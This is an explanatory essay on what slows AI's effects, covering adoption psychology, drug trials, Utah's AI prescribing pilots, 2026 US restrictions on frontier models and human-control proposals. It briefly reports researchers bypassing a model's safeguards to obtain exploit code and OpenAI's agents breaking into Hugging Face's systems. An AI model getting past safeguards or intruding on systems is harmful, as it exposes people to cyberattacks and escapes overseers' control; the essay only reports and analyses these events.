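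Habit seems to be weakening quickly. The share of British executives who did not use AI in a typical week fell from 45% to 25% in less than a year. Yotzov and colleagues find that firms with older directors are less likely to use AI, even after allowing for size, pay, productivity and industry. Habit is one possible reason, though such firms may also differ in ways the data do not capture. *Human Bottlenecks* (Borretti, 2026) argues that many people who imagine using a perfect AI tutor lack the motivation to study past the first chapter, and that AI does not supply it.

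### Distrust and excessive trust

Distrust is the most clearly psychological of these causes, although it is often mixed with others. The pollster YouGov found that among small British firms with no plans to use AI, 49% worried about data privacy and security, 30% saw no value in AI and 19% had ethical concerns. Worry about privacy may reflect distrust of the AI company, fear of a fine, or both.

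Experiments can isolate distrust more cleanly. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to predict how well business students had done, and let them bet on either a person's forecasts or a statistical model's. Participants who had watched the model make mistakes were less willing to bet on it, even if they had also seen it do better than a person. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

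The same team reported a remedy in a 2018 paper, which was to let people make small adjustments to an imperfect model's forecasts. Only 32% of participants chose to use a model's forecasts of students' test scores when they had to accept them unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each one by up to ten percentile points.

In a 2019 paper, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite tendency, which they called algorithm appreciation. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, saw a second estimate and could then revise their own. The second estimate was the same for everyone, but people moved 45% of the way towards it if they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% if they thought it came from other people.

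The two results are compatible because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm fail and were comparing it with strangers. In another of her experiments, national security professionals gave less weight to an algorithm's advice than ordinary people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

These were short tasks with simple forecasts, so the percentages don't apply to AI agents in firms. But the results suggest that firms may find it easier to start using AI than to rely on it, because employees see its mistakes during a trial. Experienced staff, whose approval a manager often needs, may be the hardest to convince. Letting them correct the output should help, but each correction takes human time, as in code review.

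### Fear of falling behind

Managers can also adopt AI too early because they fear their competitors. In a 2025 IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives, 64% said the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value. They reported that only a quarter of their AI projects had delivered the expected return. IBM sells AI services, but it had no obvious reason to understate the returns.

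This fear probably speeds up purchases more than reorganisation. A chief executive can buy subscriptions for every employee in a week and tell shareholders about it, whereas redesigning a department takes longer and may fail. That would help explain why so many firms use AI and so few report any effect. Early purchases can be useful if employees learn from them, but managers who rushed into a disappointing project may be slower to try again when the technology has improved.

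## Clinical trials of new drugs

A drug company can subscribe to an AI system as quickly as any other firm, but it can't sell a new drug until trials in people have satisfied a regulator. The trials take years, and most drugs fail them. Even if AI could design a drug in an afternoon, patients might still wait most of a decade for it. But the first Covid-19 vaccines went from design to authorisation in under a year, so at least some of the usual delay is avoidable.

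### From design to approval

Researchers first look for a molecule that acts on a disease and test it in cells and animals. If the results are good, the company asks a regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for permission to test it in people. Phase I mainly checks safety, phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and phase III measures its benefits and risks in a large group. The table combines typical group sizes from *What is the impact of patient recruitment on offshoring of clinical trials?* with average times for 2011–2020 from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*.

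| Stage | People | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Up to 100, usually healthy volunteers | 2.3 years |
| Phase II | 100 to 500 patients | 3.6 years |
| Phase III | Usually thousands of patients | 3.3 years |
| Regulatory process | None | 1.3 years |

The total is 10.5 years, close to the median of 10 years that IQVIA (2026), a health data company, reports for 2025. Other estimates are shorter. Ruxandra Teslo, who trained in genomics and works on clinical trial policy, estimates in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck* (2026) that trials take about seven years and cost more than $1 billion per drug. Teslo also notes in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that only about 10% of drugs entering trials succeed.

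### Faster research and better candidates

Suppose a drug takes five years of research and then seven years of trials. If AI made the research instant, development would still take seven years instead of twelve, making it only 1.7 times as fast. Some companies have already shortened the research stage. According to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*, the AI drug company Insilico took 12 to 18 months to go from starting a project to having a candidate for preclinical testing, compared with a typical two and a half to four years. But IQVIA (2026) found that development times across the industry grew in 2025, matching their longest in the past decade.

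Better drug candidates could help much more than faster research. If trials have room for 100 new candidates a year and 10% succeed, patients get ten new drugs a year. Instant research would bring those drugs forward by five years, but patients would still get only ten a year. Raising the success rate to 30% would give them 30 a year, even if trials took as long as before.

A higher success rate can also shorten the wait for a treatment for a particular disease. Suppose researchers test one candidate at a time, and a drug that fails takes four years while one that works takes seven. At a 10% success rate, they should expect nine failures before a success, so the wait averages 43 years. At 50%, they should expect one failure, and the wait averages 11 years. Companies usually test several candidates at once, so real waits are shorter, but fewer failures would still save time.

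There are early signs of such an improvement. IQVIA found that AI-enabled programmes at small companies had a 75% success rate in phase I over the latest three years. But phase I results are weak evidence of whether a drug works, and BioSpace reports that the data firm PitchBook had counted only ten completed trials by companies focused on AI.

### More ideas than laboratories can test

Before a drug reaches trials, somebody has to test the idea behind it in a laboratory, and AI is already producing ideas faster than many scientists can test them. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. They reported that AI saved them just under seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research.

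Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that 44% of respondents said their main bottleneck had moved downstream in the past two years, towards stages such as experiments and data collection. For 41%, the backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Of those who saved time using AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

These are self-reports, and those of the experienced programmers in METR's 2025 trial were inaccurate. The scientists also came from online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented. The study did not measure the quality of the hypotheses, and a backlog of poor ideas would do little harm to science. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study, told Gamble that many of the hypotheses seemed worth considering (*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026).

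The backlog matters most where a computer cannot do the test. Software can check a mathematical proof, but biologists who predict what a protein does have to make the protein and test it in a living system. Automated laboratories may help, though James Zou of Stanford University told Hall that they are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments and that animal work is much harder to automate. Codreanu expects clinical testing to remain necessary in the short and medium term even if AI models become very good.

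### Is intelligence the limit?

Teslo mainly argues that people confuse a trial's chance of success with its speed. In an interview, Amodei speculated that trials might take a year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo replies that a company must still recruit patients, satisfy regulators and wait for the outcome, however good the drug is.

Osteoporosis, which weakens bones, shows how slow, expensive trials can limit drug development even when the candidates are good. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause, and their response to a drug is a good predictor of how people will respond. Teslo reports that 83.7% of phase III osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with about 57.8% across all diseases. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage development. Fractures are infrequent, so a phase III trial has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost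 of $500 million to $1 billion.

Investors prefer diseases for which trials produce results sooner. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which found that blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment than solid tumours. For blood cancers, the FDA usually accepts a surrogate endpoint, an early biological sign that predicts whether patients will benefit. The study estimated that bringing a treatment to market one year sooner raises investment by 7% to 23%. Slow trials therefore delay new drugs and reduce the number that companies try to develop. They also hold back AI, which needs data from human trials to design better drugs.

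Teslo also notes that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell for decades while scientific tools improved enormously. This is good evidence that better tools are not enough. But Teslo acknowledges that the decline seems to have eased in the past decade, partly because genetics helped companies predict which drugs would work.

The strongest reply is Amodei's argument that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. Measuring a small benefit takes a large study, and regulators then have to weigh that benefit against side effects. By a standard formula, a trial needs about 630 fractures among its participants to show reliably that a drug cuts the fracture rate by a fifth, but only about 65 to show that it cuts the rate by half. A trial of a much better drug would therefore need far fewer patients or far less time.

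There is some evidence that matching drugs to patients shortens trials in practice. *An appraisal of drug development timelines in the Era of precision oncology* found that cancer drugs developed for selected patients spent a median of 58.8 months in trials, compared with 93.5 months for other cancer drugs. Companies did not choose at random which drugs to develop this way, so better matching may not explain the whole difference.

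Amodei's reply has two limits. A new drug usually has to beat the existing treatment, so even an excellent drug may show only a small advantage where good treatments already exist. A large benefit also doesn't make rare side effects easier to detect. To be 95% confident that a side effect affects fewer than one person in 1,000, researchers have to observe about 3,000 people without seeing a case. If the side effect takes five years to appear, they have to follow those people for five years.

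Amodei thinks that a trial delay of about a year per drug, with many drugs in trials at once, would still allow 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. A delay that short seems possible for infections and some cancers, where a strong effect shows up quickly. It is much less likely for ageing or osteoporosis, unless researchers find surrogate endpoints that regulators accept.

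### What changed for the Covid-19 vaccines

Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine is a real example of nearly instant research. Moderna and American government scientists settled on its design on January 13, 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Years of work on related viruses had prepared the designers. The United States authorised the vaccine on December 18, so nearly all of the eleven months between the genome's publication and authorisation went on making and testing it.

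| Part of the usual delay | What changed in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Biological waiting | The virus was spreading fast, so enough volunteers caught it within months |
| Recruitment | Moderna enrolled 30,420 people at 99 American sites in three months |
| Manufacturing | Governments helped to pay for production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked |
| Administration | Companies overlapped the phases and prepared each one before the last had finished |
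| Regulatory caution | The FDA took three weeks to decide on Pfizer's request for emergency authorisation |

The biological waiting in Covid-19 vaccine trials got shorter mainly because the pandemic made infections common. In its final analysis, Pfizer counted 170 cases of Covid-19 among its volunteers, 162 of them in people who had received a placebo. If infections had been a tenth as common, the same trial would have needed far longer to reach 170 cases. The FDA also wanted a median of two months of safety data after the last dose, and more money could not have shortened that period.

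People could have chosen to shorten even this part by running challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch a disease. Tens of thousands of people offered to take part in one through the campaign group 1Day Sooner. The first study to infect volunteers with the virus began in London in early 2021, after regulators had authorised several vaccines. Challenge trials might have saved months, but they would have exposed volunteers to a disease that had no reliable treatment, and a few hundred young volunteers could not have revealed rare side effects.

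Recruitment was quick partly because almost any healthy adult could join. A company testing a drug for a rare disease may have only a few hundred possible patients in a whole country. Still, the IQVIA Institute calls enrolment the largest opportunity to speed up trials, so ordinary trials could probably recruit somewhat faster.

The changes to manufacturing and administration were expensive choices. Companies normally wait for the results of one phase before they pay for the next, because most candidates fail. The IQVIA Institute found in its 2026 report that the gaps between trials had grown by three months. In 2020 governments took on much of the financial risk, so companies could go ahead without waiting for results.

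AI might make it affordable to start phase III trials of ordinary drugs before phase II ends, by improving the candidates. If 30% of candidates pass phase II, a company that starts phase III early wastes its money seven times out of ten. If 90% pass, it wastes its money once in ten. Teslo is right that success and speed are different things, but a higher success rate could speed up development because companies could afford to overlap the phases.

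Regulators moved quickly without dropping their main requirements. The FDA still asked for large randomised trials and for a vaccine that was at least 50% effective. The December decision was an emergency authorisation, and Pfizer's vaccine did not get full approval until August 2021. Amodei thinks the vaccines should arguably have been approved in about two months, but the large trials that measured how well they worked could not have been finished in that time.

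Much of what happened in 2020 therefore depended on priorities, but a change of mind alone would not have been enough. Governments also spent billions of dollars, and the FDA would need more staff to give every drug the same attention.

### Patients' willingness to enrol

Researchers know more about willingness to join trials among cancer patients than among most other patients. In a 2019 review of 13 studies, Joseph Unger and colleagues found that 56% of cancer patients had no suitable trial at their hospital. Another 22% had a trial available but did not qualify for it. About 15% qualified but did not enrol, and 8% enrolled.

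If everyone who qualified had joined, enrolment would have almost tripled, but 77% of patients would still have been outside any trial. The 15% who qualified but did not join also include people whose doctor never asked them. In a second review, published in 2021, Unger and colleagues found that 55% of cancer patients agreed to join a trial when offered a place.

Patients may refuse to join a trial for psychological reasons, such as fear of side effects, dislike of random assignment, or distrust of researchers, or for practical ones, such as living three hours from the hospital. AI could help find suitable patients and explain a trial to them, which should reduce some of these obstacles, but it cannot replace the patients themselves.

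### Regulators' fear of a harmful approval

If a regulator approves a harmful drug, journalists can find the victims and politicians can ask who signed the approval. People also die when it delays a good drug, but it is usually impossible to say which of them the drug would have saved. Critics argue that this difference makes regulators too cautious, even when they sincerely want to protect patients.

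Some regulators have complained about this pressure. In 1974 the FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, told Congress that he could find no case in which a congressional committee had investigated the agency's failure to approve a drug. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that a 1962 law requiring proof of effectiveness had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. Critics replied that the decline had begun before the law and that many of the missing drugs would not have worked.

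A more direct test is to calculate how much evidence regulators should require if they count both the harm of approving bad drugs and the harm of rejecting good ones. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat did this in a 2019 paper, using data on the severity of different diseases. The usual standard allows a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that does nothing. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, the best threshold was between 23.9% and 27.8%, so the usual standard was much too cautious. But for prostate cancer it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, so the standard was not cautious enough. On these figures, the FDA's mistake would be to treat different diseases too much alike.

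The FDA adjusts its approach for some drugs. *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* found that 74% of the new rare-disease drugs approved between June 2020 and May 2023 had used at least one of two programmes meant to speed up development. The drugs that used these programmes had a typical development time of 7.2 years, a year less than the rest. Part of this difference may be because the FDA picked drugs that would have moved quickly anyway.

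The FDA can even be too permissive. In 2021 it approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, although none of its outside advisers had voted that the main trial was sufficient evidence of a benefit. Patient groups had campaigned hard for the drug. AIDS activists put similar pressure on the agency in the late 1980s, and it then made promising drugs available sooner. When the people harmed by a delay are organised and visible, officials have reason to fear delay too.

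Regulators are also cautious in the trials they require, which can add far more delay than a slow review. In the study of cancer drugs, the FDA's review took a median of six months and the trials took more than six years. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to have bone density accepted as a surrogate endpoint for osteoporosis, and blames its length on scattered data, weak funding and a slow, opaque regulatory process. Accepting a surrogate does require some care, however. Suppressing irregular heartbeats was a plausible surrogate for survival, and doctors in the 1980s gave heart patients drugs that did this until a large trial showed that two of the drugs increased deaths.

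In Australia, an ethics committee reviews the science and safety of an early trial, and in most cases the company then only has to notify the regulator, which can still stop an unsafe study. In the United States, the FDA does its own review before the first dose. Teslo reports that Australian sites can start giving drugs to patients about twice as fast, though this figure comes from informal interviews with industry leaders. If careful data showed that Australian trials were equally safe, the extra American review would be hard to defend as necessary.

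Teslo recalls someone from an AI company replying that highly persuasive AI would soon overcome political obstacles like these. Meanwhile, Swissinfo reports that in April the FDA announced a pilot programme to assess how AI could make early trials faster and improve decisions. More trust in AI could reduce paperwork and duplicated reviews, but a trial that measures bone fractures would still have to wait for them to occur.

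### AI prescriptions in Utah

Trust in medical AI can grow in small steps, as a pilot programme in Utah shows. In October 2026 the state began to let an AI system from Nolla Health issue initial prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The drugs it prescribes are already approved, so the pilot does not involve testing new ones.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of review:

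1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it.
2. For 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day.
3. After that, a physician reviews a sample once a week.

The state also limited the harm a mistake could do. The pilot lasts one year and is open only to adults. The system doesn't treat severe acne, and it can choose only from skin treatments that people have approved in advance.

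Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in earlier real cases. The first stage will add little to that evidence. If physicians find no serious errors in 100 prescriptions, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3%, and if they find none in 500, it could be as high as about 0.6%. A 0.6% rate may be acceptable for an acne cream, but it would be alarming for a drug that can stop the heart.

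Utah had already tried a similar arrangement with the company Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions for 192 drugs. In that pilot, physicians check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. In the first five months, when the pilot was still in its first stage, physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Those physicians were Doctronic's own, so the state has begun an independent review.

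Physicians warned that Doctronic's earlier pilot posed risks to patients (Nolan, 2026, *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs*), and the state's Medical Board wrote to object. The state defended the safeguards in its reply and promised to involve the board more in future pilots (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026, *Medical Board Doctronic Response*). Nolla then worked with the board before launching its own pilot. The first stage of Nolla's pilot covers fewer patients than Doctronic's, perhaps because officials had become more confident, or because acne creams are safer than drugs for diabetes or depression.

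Nolla's system might need the FDA's permission as well as Utah's if it counts as a medical device. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones.

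## US government action on frontier models in 2026

In June 2026, a federal order took two AI models off the market in one evening. Governments can hold back frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time, if officials think the danger is great enough. In this case, the government delayed public release by two to three weeks and probably had little effect on research inside the companies.

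### From a voluntary scheme to a ban

The Trump administration took office in 2025 promising to free AI from government constraints. It changed course after April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software. By early May the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for such models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

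Trump planned to sign an executive order later that month. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, reports that the signing was canceled hours beforehand, after phone calls from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and other technology leaders. The draft would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days before the developer released it to other trusted partners. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The version Trump signed on June 2 allows up to 30 days.

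Companies take part voluntarily under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. Under one clause, the order may not be read as authorising a mandatory licence.

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign person could use either version. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes this extension of export controls to AI models as unprecedented. The order covered even Anthropic's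 foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The reason was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's response, a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day.

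OpenAI had meanwhile agreed to a government request to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. Around 20 companies received it on June 26, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), and the public got access on July 9. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making this kind of process the long-term default.

People disagree about whether this amounts to licensing. A White House official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that companies need no permission and decide for themselves when to release a model. But Adam Conner argues in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that after the ban on Anthropic's models, no company could treat a government request as optional. The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in August, but Conner notes in *The Many Open Questions*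 (2026) that it had not published the framework by mid-October.

Trump's public statements varied more than the policy did. On September 14 he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). By November 9 he was open to guardrails, as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026)). Ten days later he told foreign leaders that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

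These positions can be reconciled, since a president can reject general rules and still want the power to intervene case by case, which is roughly what happened in June. In September Trump also took credit for stopping Anthropic from doing "potentially bad" things.

### How much time the companies lost

| Model and users | Restricted from | Restricted until | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, all users | June 12 | July 1 | 19 days |
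| Mythos 5, some American organisations | June 12 | June 26 | 14 days |
| GPT-5.6, general public | June 26 | July 9 | 13 days |

The figure for GPT-5.6 assumes that OpenAI would otherwise have released it to everyone on June 26, as its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had planned.

Anthropic's lost revenue was probably modest. Its annual revenue rate had passed $47 billion by May, and at $47 billion a year the whole company would take in about $2.4 billion in 19 days. It lost only part of that, because its other models stayed available and Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. A longer ban would matter more, since revenue helps pay for chips and persuades investors to lend. Uncertainty could also deter investors. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) found that developers and their customers were worried about further interventions.

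Government action restricted companies' research less than their releases. Chan and colleagues point out that companies first use the relevant AI systems internally, and that existing reporting laws either do not cover that use adequately or do not specify what companies must report. The June order's 30-day window also applies before release, so a company can keep using a model for research while officials test it.

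The ban on Anthropic's models also applied to the company's own foreign staff. METR's pilot experiment, described earlier, gives a rough upper limit on the work lost. Participants with Fable 5 worked 1.8 times as fast on one programming task as those with an older model. If every researcher at Anthropic had worked at the slower speed for 19 days, each would have lost about eight days of work. The true loss was probably much smaller, because the order did not cover American staff and everyone could use Opus 4.8, which is newer than the comparison model in the experiment.

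Government testing can also slow research by taking up staff and computing power. In the month before Fable 5 launched, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on the model's cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams. In June it promised the government dedicated teams and a "significant compute allocation", but did not say how large.

Delaying every public model release by 30 days would leave releases as frequent as before, and part of the delay would overlap with testing that companies already do. But a fixed delay matters more as progress accelerates. If AI research became ten times as fast, as Chan and colleagues think possible after full automation, a model released after 30 days would trail the company's best system by what is now ten months of progress. Release rules would then slow an impact takeoff but have little effect on a capability takeoff, and outsiders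 would know less and less about what systems the companies had.

### Security, lobbying and a feud

Security interests explain much of what the government did. Officials chose which models to examine by testing their hacking ability, and put the NSA in charge of the tests. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman describe in Reuters a concern that military intelligence in China or Russia could misuse advanced models. Officials can act on that concern without panicking, even if the public does not care.

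The ban was nevertheless a poor way to reduce the risk that prompted it. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but other researchers could repeat the test. Officials may not have known this. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

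Some observers suspect the ban was retaliation against Anthropic. The administration had been fighting the company since early in the year over limits on military use of its models, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* treats the ban as part of that fight. The restriction on OpenAI two weeks later counts against this explanation, since OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the government. But officials gave Anthropic an order and OpenAI only a request, so hostility may have made them treat Anthropic more harshly even if it did not motivate the ban.

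Lobbying explains the terms of the executive order better than it explains why there was an order at all. Technology leaders stopped the first signing and the government's testing period shrank by two thirds, but Trump signed a very similar order 12 days later. If the industry could have vetoed the policy, it presumably would have done so in May.

### Rivalry with China

Rivalry with China gives American officials reasons both to restrict AI and to avoid restricting it. They want to control access to American models so that Chinese hackers can't use them. But they also want American companies to stay ahead, and Stratfor, a geopolitical analysis firm, warns that limits on release could slow innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad.

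The strength of the second reason depends on the size of the US lead over China. Trump said in August that the United States was ahead of China in AI "by a lot", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says the US leads the AI race with China*. A country with a large lead could test for a month and still be ahead. Yet a few weeks later he argued that efforts to constrain AI would please only China. His argument seems to depend less on any measured lead than on a wish to avoid regulation.

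Beliefs about a rival can be badly wrong. In 1960 many American politicians believed the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. Satellite photographs soon showed it had only a handful, but the United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. By then the programme had military and political supporters whose support did not depend on the original belief.

Rivalry between states would remain even if everyone had accurate information. Chan and colleagues warn that a state might use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that rivals who foresee this might threaten to strike first. Each government could prefer that both slow down and still refuse to go first. Trust would help, but a government can't safely trust a rival without some way to check what it is doing, such as monitoring large data centres. Rival companies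 face the same problem, except that their government can impose limits on them, whereas great powers have no authority above them. Altman made this point in September, when he supported a slower pace and asked for the government's help with "international coordination".

### How people judge unfamiliar dangers

The psychologist Paul Slovic has studied why some risks alarm people much more than others. His 1987 paper *Perception of Risk* describes a study in which people ranked 30 activities and technologies by how dangerous they were. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, put nuclear power first. Experts put it twentieth, and their rankings followed the number of deaths each hazard caused in a year.

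Slovic found that two groups of characteristics, dread and unfamiliarity, explained most of the public's judgements. Dread is high when a danger seems uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic, involuntary and unfairly distributed. Unfamiliarity is high when a danger is new, invisible, poorly understood by scientists or slow to show its effects. Nuclear power scored high on both. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted the government to regulate it strictly.

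By these criteria, AI agents that escape human control should frighten people much more than a chatbot that helps with homework. As more people use AI every day, it should become less unfamiliar, but dread may not decline. Slovic did not think the public was simply mistaken, because people care about consent, fairness and the chance of catastrophe, which a count of past deaths leaves out. Past deaths are an especially poor guide to the risk of a technology whose worst possible accident has never happened.

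Public concern about AI was already widespread in 2025, when the administration was removing rules. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. In a Gallup survey that spring, 80% wanted rules for AI safety even if the rules slowed development. Sacks has cited a poll in which 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 83% of people in China (Fortune, 2025). This concern may have made intervention politically safe a year later, but something else must have prompted the government to act when it did.

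A vivid demonstration is more likely to have prompted officials to act. Mythos showed them what a model could do to real software, and the Amazon report gave them a specific example. The most alarming incident of the year came in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, but it did not persuade the president. Amodei cited the attack in an essay as a reason to slow down, and two days later Trump called the danger a hoax. Incidents therefore probably matter most to people who already take the danger seriously.

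Electoral pressure doesn't neatly explain the later change either. ABC News described AI as a growing political liability in September, but Trump's more conciliatory remarks came only after the midterm elections on November 3, when he no longer needed those voters. He may still have drawn lessons from the results.

### What slowed nuclear power

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody died, and researchers have found little or no effect on the health of people nearby. But in CBS News polls, approval for building more nuclear plants fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% just after the accident. The federal regulator issued no new operating licences for almost a year.

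US utilities ordered about 40 nuclear reactors in 1973 and only two in 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident, which suggests that fear did not end the industry's growth. Demand for electricity was growing much more slowly than utilities had expected, interest rates were high, and reactors were taking longer and costing more to build.

Fear and cost are hard to separate completely, because frightened voters can support rules that make construction more expensive. In a 2020 study of American reactors, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that most of the increase in costs between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses such as engineering and supervision. Changing safety rules contributed to this increase, since builders sometimes had to redesign half-finished plants, but so did poor management and falling productivity on building sites.

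France kept building reactors through the 1980s and came to get about three quarters of its electricity from them. Slovic and colleagues compared surveys from France and the United States and found that the French thought nuclear power about as risky as Americans did, but had more trust in the experts and officials who ran it. Trust in those in charge may therefore matter more than the level of fear.

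American reactors already under construction during the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 fared better than new projects. Utilities finished about 50 of them, and nuclear output more than doubled by 1990. A frightening AI accident might similarly stop new data centres while existing ones kept running. But utilities had little reason to fight for nuclear power, because it was getting more expensive. AI companies and their customers would resist a public backlash much more strongly, because AI is getting cheaper and its revenue is growing quickly.

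### Late reactions, then abrupt ones

People tend to underestimate anything that grows by a constant percentage. In their 1975 paper *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an imaginary pollution index that rose from 3 to 148 in four years and asked them to predict its value five years later. At the same rate of growth, it would pass 20,000. About two thirds of the answers were below a tenth of the correct figure.

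This mistake can delay a government's response by years. Suppose a dangerous capability doubles every four months and is now at an eighth of the level that would make it a serious threat. It will reach that level in a year. An official who expects it to keep rising by the same amount every four months, instead of doubling, will think there are four years and eight months left. If it takes a year to pass a law and hire experts, that official should start immediately but will see no need to hurry.

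Better information can help. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Joris Lammers and colleagues found that many Americans thought the virus was spreading roughly linearly. Those who learned to recognise exponential growth became more supportive of social distancing. But exponential growth often stops, so an official who assumes it will continue can also be wrong. Waiting for better evidence is sometimes sensible, particularly when forecasters disagree as much as they do about AI.

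A late start makes an abrupt response more likely, because unprepared officials have few options when a shock arrives. Trump revoked the previous administration's AI order in January 2025 and did not issue a full replacement for more than 16 months. PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, a former technology adviser to President Biden, argues that officials who dismissed the risks had hired no experts and were left with an "almost vibes-based system" for approving models. A shock also changes what people pay attention to. Events that are easy to picture seem more likely, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the availability heuristic in 1973.

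The available legal tools also contributed. The Commerce Department could impose export controls by letter, but Congress had not created a process for testing a model, setting conditions and hearing an appeal. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. If such a process had existed, officials who were just as worried might have asked for a better filter and left Fable 5 on the market.

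### Human control as a deliberate limit

Some governments want people to remain a limit on AI even if it could operate without them. On November 30, 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement that humans must always stay in control of AI. Britain plans to pursue this "Manchester Compact" when it chairs the G20 group of major economies in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, independent checks, beneficial use, and disclosure of risks and incidents.

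Burnham was particularly concerned about AI that improves itself without human direction, so the proposal targets the research loop, which the American measures mostly do not address. It is still a proposal, and Burnham has indicated that a British law should wait until countries agree on principles. Trump's opposition to robust regulation makes a strong agreement unlikely for now.

People who see such limits as bottlenecks to remove can argue that delay does harm. If faster research would bring a cure forward by a year, patients die when a committee holds that research up. Countries that insist on human approval could also fall behind those that don't. The approval might give the appearance of control without making anyone safer, since people who supervise reliable machines tend to stop paying attention.

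As the other steps in research speed up, a human review of fixed length takes up a larger share of each round, as in Amdahl's law. The pressure to drop the review therefore also grows, just as the systems become more powerful.

One argument for keeping the limit is that some mistakes are permanent. Suppose delaying by a month means losing a month of benefits, while a loss of control would destroy the benefits of the next hundred years. The delay is worth it if it reduces the chance of losing control by more than one in 1,200. Slower progress may also be valuable because it gives more time for defence. Chan and colleagues observe that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to each patient.

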